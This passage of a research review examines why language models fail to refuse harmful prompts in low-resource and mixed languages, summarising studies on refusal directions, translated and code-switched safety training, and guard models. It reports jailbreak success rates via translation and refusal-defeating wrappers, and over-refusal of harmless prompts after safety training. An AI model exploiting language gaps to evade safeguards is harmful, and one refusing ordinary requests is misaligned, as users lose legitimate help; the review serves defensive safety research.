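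Their own measurements only partly support this. They used the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are further apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, so the model separated the Yoruba prompts better. Yet it complied with 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, so poor separation can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, and only Gemma 2 separated the Yoruba prompts worst.

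*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* supports the other explanation, that models recognize harm but don't act on it. The researchers derived a direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in 23 languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, and many fell below the range in which models refuse.

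The researchers then tried to repair the failures without retraining the models. They built a small classifier on the activations and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. They added the direction to the model's activations when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed the direction when it labelled a prompt harmless. Across six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

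A third of the harmful prompts still got through, and the reason varied by model. In Gemma, the classifier missed the harm in 94% of these failures. In 68% of Qwen's failures, the classifier detected the harm but the model answered anyway.

*Minionese* supports one explanation for the lowest tier of languages and the other for the tiers above it. For languages such as Hindi and Turkish, simple classifiers could detect harm in the models' activations even when the models didn't refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the lowest tier, the same classifiers did little better than chance in the later layers, which suggests that the models hadn't recognized the harm.

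The two papers disagree about Yoruba, possibly in part because they use different kinds of harmless prompts and examine different layers. In *Minionese*, each harmless prompt matches a harmful one in structure and length, so a classifier has to detect the harm. The other study extends Wang and colleagues' dataset, in which the harmless prompts are everyday instructions from a separate collection. A classifier could distinguish these from the harmful prompts partly by topic or style, so its high accuracy may exaggerate how well the models recognize harm.

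Other evidence from low-resource languages is also mixed. Oppong and colleagues found that little of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English carries over to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. This fits the idea that harm goes unrecognized in those languages, though they describe their evidence as correlational.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment in three more languages, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful prompts, before and after she added the English direction to its activations.

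| Language | Before | After | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

English had a silhouette score of 0.356. In Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, the model had the right mechanism and needed only a stronger signal. In Bashkir and Tajik, a stronger signal prevented only about half of the failures. Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik prompts did not reliably control refusal in any language, including the one they came from.

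These results come from one model and machine translations, which Ivanova checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Some of the poor separation may come from translation errors. She also reports compliance only for harmful prompts. Adding the direction to every prompt can make a model refuse harmless ones too, so the improvement may have come with a lot of over-refusal.

### What does each explanation predict about training data?

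If a model detects harmful prompts but doesn't refuse them, a small dataset may be enough to fix this. One method improved refusal in low-resource languages with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, while a typical safety dataset has thousands. It needed both kinds to find the right threshold. The method changes activations while the model runs, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning would need as few examples, but it does suggest that translating a few hundred prompts carefully could be better than translating thousands badly.

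If the model doesn't recognize the harm in a prompt, training it on more refusals won't teach it what the words mean. It may instead learn a shortcut, such as refusing anything in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B seemed close to this before any intervention, refusing 43.5% of the harmful Yoruba prompts and 39.8% of the harmless ones. Such a model probably needs training on ordinary text in the language first, then on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. Mixed-language prompts could help too, but only if the translated words include the ones that make the prompt harmful.

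*Minionese* proposes a third explanation for failures on mixed prompts, that mixing disrupts how a model identifies the language it is reading. The Cohere Labs team suspects something similar. If this is right, even perfect full translations wouldn't fix the problem, and a developer would need mixed examples. This is still a hypothesis, because the relevant internal measurements in *Minionese* used full translations and the Cohere Labs evidence comes from a preliminary experiment on a single prompt.

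The *TukaBench* results suggest the opposite for newer models. Akinode and colleagues found that models already refused mixed African-language prompts at rates close to those for English prompts. In four of the five models above, the gap from English was larger for full translations. GPT-5.2 refused 82.7% of the mixed prompts and 83.1% of the English ones, so training on mixed prompts of this kind would have almost no gap to close.

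## What does training on translated safety data do to refusal?

Training a chat model on safety data in many languages usually makes it refuse far more harmful prompts in those languages. It is harder to establish how much of the improvement comes from the added languages, because training on English refusals also improves refusal in other languages, and few studies train a comparison model on English alone.

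The idea of training on translated safety data dates from 2023, when Deng, Zhang and colleagues, who built MultiJail, proposed Self-Defence. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe it as a way of collecting safety data and combining it with general examples for supervised fine-tuning. In *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) translated 745 harmful English questions into eight other languages. They used the resulting benchmark to fine-tune Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and cut its attack success rate by 96.2%. They also used this benchmark to test models, so the figure may partly reflect familiarity with the questions.

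### Is English enough?

In June 2026, Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the same models on different sets of languages. To build their dataset, RefusEU, they translated only the instructions and the lists of crimes and writing styles, and language models then wrote the questions and answers separately in each of the 12 languages. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding languages without translation errors in the prompts.

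The researchers started with versions of Llama 8B and 70B that answered most harmful questions because other developers had removed the refusal direction. They then used DPO to restore refusal. The table shows the average ASR after this training in six higher-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six lower-resource ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

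| Training data | Items | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
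| All 12, balanced | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |
| Original Llama, refusal intact | – | 2.02% | 18.49% | 1.61% | 4.42% |

English-only training left large safety gaps in the 70B model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.80% of the Slovenian prompts, compared with 1.47% after balanced training. The 8B model did better in the lower-resource languages with English alone. The paper's text describes the balanced data as best for both models, but across all 12 languages that data gave the 8B model the highest attack success rate of the four training sets.

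The balanced set was also 12 times larger than the English one, and each run went through its data three times, so the balanced models got about 12 times as much training. Quantity probably doesn't fully explain the 70B result, though. The set of six higher-resource languages was six times larger than the English one, and the model trained on it still had an ASR of 5.18% in the languages the set didn't cover. Adding the lower-resource languages and dropping English lowered that to 2.86% with less than twice as much data.

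In a second set of runs, Krasnodębska and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant and trained a separate copy of the 8B model on each language alone. In 7 of the 11 languages other than English, the English-trained copy had a lower ASR than the copy trained on that language. In Latvian, for example, the ASR was 6.16% after English training and 8.07% after Latvian training. Transfer from Latvian to English was much worse, with the Latvian-trained copy giving harmful answers to 35% of the English prompts.

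One possible reason is that the data was weaker in some languages. A reviewer checked machine translations of 100 items per language and found that every chosen answer was a valid refusal. The rejected answer was dangerous in 93 of the English items but only 63 of the Latvian and 57 of the German. DPO trains a model on the contrast between the two answers, so many Latvian and German pairs trained it to prefer a refusal to a harmless reply.

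The language of the replies may matter too. In the lower-resource languages, the 8B model replied in the language of the question 47% of the time after English-only training and 70% after balanced training. In Slovak, the English-trained 8B model did so 23% of the time. The 70B versions nearly always replied in the language of the question. If most of the 8B model's other replies were in English, it may have been refusing in the language where it refuses best. An English refusal still prevents a harmful answer, but a Slovak speaker may not be able to read the explanation.

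These results don't measure over-refusal. RefusEU has no harmless questions with helpful answers, so nothing in the training rewards the model for answering, and the researchers didn't test whether it still answered such questions. They tested general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and the scores hardly changed. On 50 short writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence, the 70B model's average correctness score in the lower-resource languages fell from 4.15 to 3.31 out of 5 after balanced training. Unnecessary refusals could explain some of that drop, but the scores could also be wrong, since several columns are identical under fluency and correctness.

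Krasnodębska and colleagues also tried translating when the model was answering. A separate model translated each writing task into English for Llama to answer, then translated the answer back. This made the 8B models' answers in lower-resource languages more fluent and correct, but made little difference to the 70B models. The researchers didn't measure refusal, so these results aren't evidence that translating a prompt into English makes a model safer.

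### Translating the frame and writing the harmful part directly

Neuwinger and colleagues ran the largest training experiment, published in October 2026 with the MSafeTemp dataset. Its design lies between full translation and code-switching. Each finished prompt is in one language, as in full translation, but the pipeline handles the frame and the harmful span separately, as in phrase replacement. The translator receives only a frame with empty slots, so it should be less likely to refuse.

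The training set began with 2,000 harmful English prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset and covers 44 languages. In each language, a prompt has three versions of its frame, and each frame has five sets of harmful phrases, which gives up to 15 harmful versions compared with one from ordinary translation.

Varying the phrases seems to matter. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested existing models, most of the harmful answers came from templates that produced them with some phrases but not others. A test with a single set of phrases would have missed about half of the templates that could produce a harmful answer. Local names and generic phrases led to harmful answers about equally often when the rest of the wording was the same, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that got through did so with both.

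The researchers then trained several small open models. Refusals made up about a tenth of the SFT mix by weight, answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones about a sixth, and general instructions the rest. They also added 25,000 short harmless requests because nearly every short request in the safety data that began with "Write" or "Explain" would otherwise have been paired with a refusal.

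The table shows results for the chat versions of four models before training, after SFT and after DPO. The first two columns are averages over up to 60 languages for prompts based on HarmBench, which the team kept out of training. The last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | ASR | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 67.9% → 68.5% |
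| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 75.6% → 76.2% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 50.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.8% → 72.4% |

SFT removed most of the harmful answers from the three models that had often given them. Apertus-v1.5 gave few before training, and its ASR rose slightly after SFT, then fell after DPO. The gains extended to prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to defeat refusal, which the training data also included. Llama's rate of harmful answers to these prompts fell from 24.6% before training to 0.5% after DPO.

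The large reductions in ASR are probably real, even though a single model judged all the replies. Two other judges rated a sample of 5,000 replies from Llama and Apertus-8B. Their ratings of individual replies often differed from the main judge's, mostly because the main judge was stricter, but both sets of ratings showed a clear drop in ASR between the original and final models.

The mathematics scores are the most obvious cost, and Llama lost over 15 points. I doubt that the refusals caused most of this. Neuwinger and colleagues also trained base models, which have had no chat training, on the safety data without the general instructions. For five base models, the mathematics scores changed as follows:

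- Apertus fell from 49.9% to 44.7%
- Apertus-v1.5 fell from 67.6% to 66.8%
- Llama-3.1 rose from 56.0% to 56.3%
- Olmo-3 rose from 75.4% to 80.8%
- Qwen3.5 rose from 85.1% to 89.5%

Apertus-v1.5 fell to 58.0% instead of 66.8% when training included the general instructions. The researchers suspect that the quality of the general data also contributed to the loss. A developer with better general data might avoid much of it, although base models may respond differently from chat models that already do well at mathematics.

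The experiment compares each trained model with its own starting point, not with a copy trained on the English prompts alone or on plain translations of them. It therefore can't show whether the other languages were necessary or whether the templates are better than ordinary translation.

### Over-refusal outside English

After SFT, Llama and Olmo refused many more harmless prompts, but only in languages other than English. On harmless prompts that resemble HarmBench's, Olmo's over-refusal rate stayed at 10.3% in English but rose from 2.7% to 28.4% in the other languages. Llama's stayed at 6.4% in English and rose from 4.5% to 14.1% in the others.

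The refusal rates need careful interpretation because some of the "harmless" labels are doubtful and the judge counted partial refusals. When Neuwinger and colleagues counted only complete refusals, most of the increase after SFT disappeared, which suggests that the models had mainly become more hesitant.

DPO reduced the problem because of how the team made the preference pairs. They sampled several answers to each training prompt from the fine-tuned model and had a judge label them. A harmful prompt produced a pair only if its answers included both a refusal and a harmful answer. The fine-tuned model rarely gave harmful answers, so few harmful prompts qualified. For harmless prompts, the chosen answer was helpful and the rejected answer was a refusal, which the team could get by instructing the model to refuse. Of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus, 53,184 came from harmless prompts. DPO in this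 experiment therefore mostly taught the model when not to refuse, whereas with RefusEU it taught only refusal.

DPO didn't work equally well for every model. Olmo still refused 19.8% of the harmless look-alikes after DPO, about seven times its original rate. Llama returned almost to its original rate on those prompts, but not on OR-Bench, a separate English test of over-refusal. There, its refusal rate rose from 4.6% before training to 35.7% after SFT, then fell to 24.8% after DPO. The researchers' judge considered about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts harmful, so the ideal refusal rate isn't zero. Even so, Llama seems to have become considerably more cautious in English too, which the look-alikes didn't show.

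### Does the training reach other languages?

MSafeTemp's tests include 16 languages that its training data doesn't. The improvement in those was nearly as large, as these average ASRs before SFT and after DPO show:

| Model | 43 training languages other than English | 16 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |

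Some of the 16 languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, for instance, and Urdu to Hindi. But Basque has no known relatives, and Llama's attack success rate in Basque still fell from 29.2% to 1.5%. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's refusal mechanism is largely shared between languages. The amount of text in a language that a model was trained on before safety training may matter more than whether the safety data includes that language.

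Transfer was weakest in two African languages, Zulu, where Apertus-8B's ASR fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, and Hausa, where it fell from 11.1% to 6.9%. Training on a language did not always lower ASR either. In Amharic, one of the 44 training languages, Olmo's ASR rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The original Olmo may have written such poor Amharic that its replies were rarely harmful, and training may have made them more coherent without making the model refuse reliably. Nobody appears to have checked this.

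Refusal of harmless prompts also spread. Averaging the published rates for Llama after DPO gives 4.8% over-refusal in the 43 training languages and 6.8% in the 16 others. In Irish, which wasn't in the training data, the rate rose from 0% to 14.8%. Apertus-8B's rate rose from 0% to 27.3% in Yoruba, which was in the training data. Some languages had fewer than 30 usable replies, so the Yoruba rate could come from a handful of refusals and may not mean that the model learned to refuse Yoruba in general.

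Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 8B trained on RefusEU. On MultiJail's nine languages other than English, its average ASR was 0.0%, compared with 3.3% for the original Llama and 0.9% for the version trained on MSafeTemp. Only one of the nine, Italian, is in RefusEU, so this looks like almost perfect transfer from European languages to languages such as Bengali and Javanese, but a model that refused every prompt would get the same score. The RefusEU model needs to be tested on harmless prompts before it can be called the safest of the three.

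### Do the answers need translating too?

Translating only the prompts would be less work than translating the refusals too, but the model would then learn to answer Thai questions in English. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, and safety training may include that reasoning, so a developer would also have to decide whether to translate it.

The only direct comparison I know of is a small experiment from a five-week BlueDot course project, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* (Al Sahili, 2026). The project took a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons in the user's language, fine-tuned it on versions of STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples with reasoning, and tested it in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. GPT-4o mini did the translation, and a Llama 3 model judged the replies. The table shows the average share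 of replies judged safe on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English prompts, English reasoning | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Translating the prompts added 14.5 points on one test and 7.8 on the other. Translating the reasoning, whose benefit Al Sahili emphasises, added only 2.1 and 1.0. These smaller gains could easily be chance, since the study used one small model and gave no error estimates. The results in Hindi were also inconsistent.

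The improvement from translated prompts is more convincing, but the post doesn't report whether the translated sets contained more examples than the English one. If they included all five languages, the model may have had several times as much training. There was also no test of over-refusal, and a model with so few parameters could have raised its safety score partly by refusing more requests of all kinds.

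A better reason to translate the answers may be to improve the user's experience. Of the existing models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested on RefusEU, GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest attack success rate (ASR), at about 1%, but it nearly always refused with the same English sentence, regardless of the question's language. ASR counts only harmful answers, so it doesn't measure whether a model can explain its refusal in the user's language.

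### What harmless data does by itself

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) show in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* that, for small models, a before-and-after comparison isn't enough to conclude that refusals in the training data caused a change in refusal. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 ordinary questions and answers, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into eight languages. They fine-tuned six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on one language at a time.

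To measure safety, they used 440 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, with native speakers reviewing the translations, and counted how often each model complied. These are two of the most extreme results:

| Model and language of harmless data | English prompts | Prompts in the training language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

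Suppose a developer trained Qwen3-0.6B on translated Hindi refusals and its compliance with harmful Hindi prompts fell from 42.3% to 4%. Measured against a copy trained on harmless Hindi data, the refusals would account for less than one point of that 38-point drop. A developer who only compared compliance before and after training would overestimate their effect. With Gemma, the same comparison could underestimate the effect. If compliance stayed at 17.7% after training on Portuguese safety data, the data would appear to have done nothing, although harmless Portuguese data would have let compliance rise to 60.3%.

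A useful control is therefore a copy of the model trained on an equal amount of harmless data, in the same languages and with the same settings. The difference between the two copies estimates the effect of training on refusals. The comparison also needs a test on harmless prompts. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B complied less with ordinary requests too, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was deteriorating rather than becoming safer.

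Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the changes in compliance. Native speakers judged at most 2% of the sampled training translations inaccurate in every language except Irish, where they judged 17% inaccurate. Changes in general ability don't consistently explain them either, because compliance rose in some models whose knowledge scores improved and in others whose scores fell. The training settings were unusually aggressive, but training with gentler ones still raised Gemma's compliance with harmful Portuguese prompts from 17.7% to 42.5%.

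The effect was generally smaller in the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, but Gemma-3-4B still complied with about four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts after training on harmless Portuguese data.

This is unlikely to account for the main RefusEU result, in which balanced training cut the average ASR across the 12 languages from 59.4% to 3.5% for the 8B model and from 67.9% to 0.5% for the 70B model. It matters more for small differences between training sets, such as the 2.7-point gap between English-only and balanced data for the 8B model. It also complicates MSafeTemp's results, because nearly three-quarters of its SFT mix was general instruction data. Some of the change in refusal could come from that data, and training a copy of each model on it alone would show how much.

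### Does translated training cover mixed prompts?

The RefusEU and MSafeTemp tests and Al Sahili's experiment all use prompts written in a single language. The evidence on prompts that mix languages comes from guard models, so it is indirect.

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained guard models on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million came from WildGuardMix and its machine translations, and the rest were real conversations with chatbots. They tested the models on three versions of the Aegis safety test: the English original, full translations, and prompts that mix languages. The scores are F1, and Llama Guard 3 is included for comparison.

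| Guard model | English | Translated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5, 7B) | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| PolyGuard (Ministral, 8B) | 87.0 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5, 0.5B) | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |

All three PolyGuard models did better on the mixed prompts than on the full translations, although they were trained mainly on text in one language at a time. The English words in a mixed prompt probably help. The smallest model benefited most, which makes sense if it understands the other languages least well.

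The harder mixtures in CSRT, which combine up to ten languages in a sentence, caused scores to drop more. The 7B model scored 94.1 on the English prompts and 88.6 on the mixed ones, and the smallest model fell from 94.4 to 84.1. These scores are less informative than the Aegis ones because nearly all the CSRT prompts are harmful, so a guard model that labelled everything unsafe would score very well.

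The real conversations could have contained some language mixing, so translation may not explain the whole result. But on other tests, a version of the 7B model trained without those conversations scored within 1.5 points of the full version. Kumar and colleagues also tried removing low-quality translations from the training data and found no consistent benefit, since it had opposite effects on the two larger models. This is mildly reassuring about translation errors, at least for guard models.

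Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) used much less translated data in *MrGuard*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter guard model on 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in other languages, each with an explanation of why the prompt was safe or unsafe. They then used reinforcement learning, starting with prompts close to the English originals and gradually adding ones with more slang and local references. The table compares the model's F1 scores with those of guard models trained on other data, both on MultiJail's English prompts and on mixed versions of them.

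| Guard model | Training data | English | Mixed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 30,000 English, 6,000 multilingual, with reasoning | 98.2 | 96.7 | 1.5 |
| GuardReasoner | 127,000 English, with reasoning | 95.4 | 93.0 | 2.4 |
| WildGuard | 86,800 English | 95.2 | 81.8 | 13.3 |
| DuoGuard | 1.68 million English, 100,000 multilingual | 90.6 | 71.2 | 19.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 30,000 English | 86.7 | 45.6 | 41.1 |

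Like CSRT, MultiJail is limited by having almost no harmless prompts. The models also differ in size and training method, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the translations. But GuardReasoner was trained on no examples in other languages and lost only 2.4 points on mixed prompts, while DuoGuard was trained on 100,000 and lost 19.4. Training a guard model to explain its decisions may therefore help more with mixed prompts than adding translated examples.

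## What does training on mixed-language safety data do to refusal?

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained copies of one chat model on code-switched and fully translated versions of the same safety data. The closest evidence comes from guard models. One experiment trained a chat model on Singlish, the everyday Singaporean mixture of English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, but it didn't include translated data.

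### The same prompts in full Bengali and in mixed Bengali

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman et al., 2026) trained a small guard model on different versions of the same Bengali prompts. Each of the 10,245 prompts is labelled safe, offensive, harmful or severe. Most of the unsafe ones come from datasets translated or adapted from English, so the Bengali version is close to what full translation produces.

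To make the mixed version, they translated each Bengali prompt into English, Hindi or Urdu with NLLB. A second program matched words between the two versions, and they swapped about 40% of the Bengali words for their matches. They also made a romanized version, in the Latin letters that many Bengali speakers use online.

The scores below are based on F1, which combines two rates. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, and recall (*R*) is the share of harmful texts that the guard model flags. Then

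F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

usually multiplied by 100. Because this guard model chooses among four labels, Kabir and colleagues calculated F1 for each label and averaged the four results.

| Test prompts | Trained on full Bengali | Trained on mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bengali | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
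| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

The copy of the model trained on mixed prompts scored 6.0 points lower than the copy trained on full Bengali when tested on full Bengali, but 9.6 points higher when tested on mixed prompts. The copy trained on all three versions scored best on every test, but it had three times as many training examples.

These gaps are large compared with the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, which is about 1.5 points either way for the model trained on everything. But the team trained the model only once, so some of the difference could come from randomness in training.

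The mixed prompts in this comparison were also unusual because about 60% of their words were still Bengali, which probably explains why the copy trained on them did fairly well on full Bengali. Code-switching augmentation normally puts foreign words into English sentences, so the model would have much less Bengali to learn from. This version also saved no translation work, because each mixed prompt started as a complete Bengali one.

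The same program generated the mixed training and test prompts, so the copy trained on mixed prompts may have learned the program's quirks. In one harmless prompt, where a customer asks how to get help from a seller, the program replaced the Bengali word for "help" with the English word "for". Nobody checked the mixed prompts by hand. Kabir and colleagues also cite earlier research in which synthetic mixing improved performance less than real mixed text did.

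The scores are a weak measure of over-refusal, because 576 of the 698 safe test prompts are product complaints. A guard model can tell a complaint about packaging from a request for help with a crime by topic alone. Some errors may also be irrelevant to refusal, since confusing "harmful" with "severe" lowers the score but wouldn't change whether a chat model should decline.

The largest gap in the table is between scripts. Training the guard model on full Bengali or mixed Bengali did not prepare it for Bengali in Latin letters. Six existing chat models had the same weakness, responding appropriately to 78.3% of unsafe prompts in Bengali script, 77.0% of mixed prompts and 68.0% of romanized ones. These models handled mixed prompts almost as well as Bengali script, so a developer might gain more by training them on romanized text than on mixed prompts.

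### Natural Singlish and translated Tamil

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua et al., 2025) describes a guard model trained mainly on text in which people had mixed languages themselves. The Singapore government uses the model to check chatbot inputs and outputs. About 78% of its 26,207 training texts are comments from Singaporean online forums, another 8% are comments that GPT-4o mini rewrote as chatbot requests, and the remaining 14% are English texts from public datasets.

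Developers can also produce mixed prompts by rewriting comments in this way. In the team's instructions to GPT-4o mini, a question about the best places to eat in Singapore becomes "where can I find the best makan spots in Singapore, leh?" "Makan" is Malay for "eat", and "leh" is a Singlish particle. Because the method starts from how local people write, the switches between languages are less likely to fall in odd places, but it only works where enough mixed text exists online.

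The team also had GPT-4o mini translate the Singlish texts into Malay and Tamil, then compared four training sets on three Tamil tests. The scores are F1 for choosing between safe and unsafe.

| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final mix (85% Singlish, 15% English) | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish plus translated Malay and Tamil | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
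| Translated Tamil only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

The guard model trained only on Tamil did worst on Tamil, with an especially low score of 9.2. If at least half of the texts it flagged were unsafe, it must have missed about 95% of the unsafe texts.

Bad translations are a likely cause. After reviewing some by hand, Tan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o mini had either removed the toxicity or misunderstood the context. If toxic comments become harmless in Tamil but are still labelled unsafe, the classifier's safe and unsafe training examples differ little. The classifier may then label nearly everything safe, especially if most of the training texts are safe, as they were in the final mix (87%).

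The fairest comparison in the table is between the two middle rows, because both training sets contain the Singlish texts. Adding the translations lowered the score by 27.8, 9.1 and 6.9 points on the three tests. This is good evidence that poor translations can make a guard model worse even when it is also trained on natural data, but it doesn't show that good translations would.

It is also weak evidence for language mixing. The final training set has no Tamil-only texts, so the model's Tamil scores must come mostly from what it learned in other languages. Much of the improvement over training on Singlish alone seems to come from ordinary English, which makes up only 15% of the final set but accompanied gains of 15.6, 18.9 and 41.5 points. The paper reports an average F1 of 80.3 with Singaporean comments alone and 81.5 with English added, so English may matter much more for Tamil than for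 the other languages. Alternatively, the training sets in the Tamil experiment may have differed in other ways, such as filtering.

LionGuard 2 is a poor guide to chat models because its training adjusts only a small classifier. The classifier's input is 3,072 numbers that an OpenAI model produces from each text. If those numbers represent Tamil badly, more Tamil training data cannot improve them. Fine-tuning changes how a chat model itself processes text, so a chat model might learn more from the same translations.

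In a pilot experiment, the team fine-tuned a larger guard model, Llama Guard 3, on about 31,000 Singlish sentences. The fine-tuned model scored 89.8 on the Singlish version of RabakBench, compared with 55.2 for the standard Llama Guard 3. Training on natural mixed text can therefore greatly improve a guard model's performance on similar text. But the training also taught Llama Guard what the Singapore government counts as unsafe, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from learning the language.

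### A chat model trained on Singlish

One team further trained a Llama 3 chat model on naturally mixed text, using Singlish collected from online sources. They chose this text because they thought machine translation might miss mixed and culturally specific expressions.

The study compared SFT and DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than pairs. KTO is convenient for mixed-language data because a developer who finds a toxic Singlish reply online can use it without writing a matching good one.

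The trained model produced far less toxic text in Singlish, and the improvement carried over to an English test. Lower toxicity does not imply more refusal, however, because a model can stop writing insults and still give polite instructions for something dangerous. Singlish also takes most of its vocabulary from English, so the model could probably already understand most of the training text. A mixture of English and Yoruba would be much harder for it.

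A direct test of the two methods would require training four copies of a chat model. Three would get the same seed prompts, one in the original English, one in full translation and one in code-switched form. The fourth would get harmless text in the same languages, because Hawkins and colleagues found that harmless data alone can change refusal.

All four copies would need the same number of examples. Translating 1,000 prompts into ten languages produces 10,000 examples, while mixing all ten languages into each prompt produces only 1,000. The three safety sets should also have equivalent answers, in languages chosen by the same rule. Otherwise, a difference in refusal might come from the answers.

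The tests should include mixed-language prompts written by people, along with full translations and harmless prompts. Confused answers should have a separate label, as in the Cohere Labs experiment.

### Results from outside safety

The main reason to expect code-switched safety data to work is that code-switched training data has helped on other tasks. Gupta and colleagues report that models trained on mixed text can outperform much larger models trained without it, and that synthetic mixed data can improve results in low-resource languages without worsening them in high-resource ones.

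Training on mixed-language data can also make a model worse. *Adding Robust Code-Switching Capabilities to High Performance Multilingual ASR* (2026) fine-tuned Whisper, a speech recognition model that was already good at English and German, on sentences mixing the two. A language model wrote the sentences, and a speech synthesizer read them aloud. Standard fine-tuning on this data increased the word error rate on German by up to 418%. More elaborate methods of generating the data didn't solve the problem, but a more careful training method did.

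Speech recognition is a very different task from refusal, and the synthetic voices may have caused some of the damage. But the result suggests that if a model already refuses well in a language, fine-tuning it on artificially mixed text could make it worse at handling ordinary text in that language. Developers should therefore test it on unmixed prompts too.

### Why random replacement may teach little

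If a program replaces words at random, most of the mixed prompts will still contain harmful words in English. Suppose it replaces each word with a probability of 30%, and two words make a prompt harmful. It will replace both in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of prompts. In the other 91%, a model can still find an English word that signals harm.

More generally, if the program replaces each word with probability *r* and *k* words carry the harm, it replaces all of them in a share *r*<sup>*k*</sup> of prompts:

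| Chance of replacing each word | One harmful word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |

*CoSDA-ML* makes new random choices for each training batch, which helps a little. With the 30% setting, a prompt with two harmful words has a 9% chance of having both replaced in a single pass through the data, and about a 25% chance of this happening at least once in three passes. But in each pass, about 91% of these prompts still contain at least one of the harmful words in English.

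The remaining English matters because a model learns less from examples it already gets right. In SFT, if a model gives the correct next word a probability of *p*, the training step pushes up that word's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose that a model starts a refusal with a probability of 95% when it sees an English cue and 5% when it doesn't. Its initial push towards refusal, added up over 1,000 prompts, would be:

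- 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 for full translations
- (90 × 0.95) + (910 × 0.05) = 131 for prompts with 30% of words replaced at random

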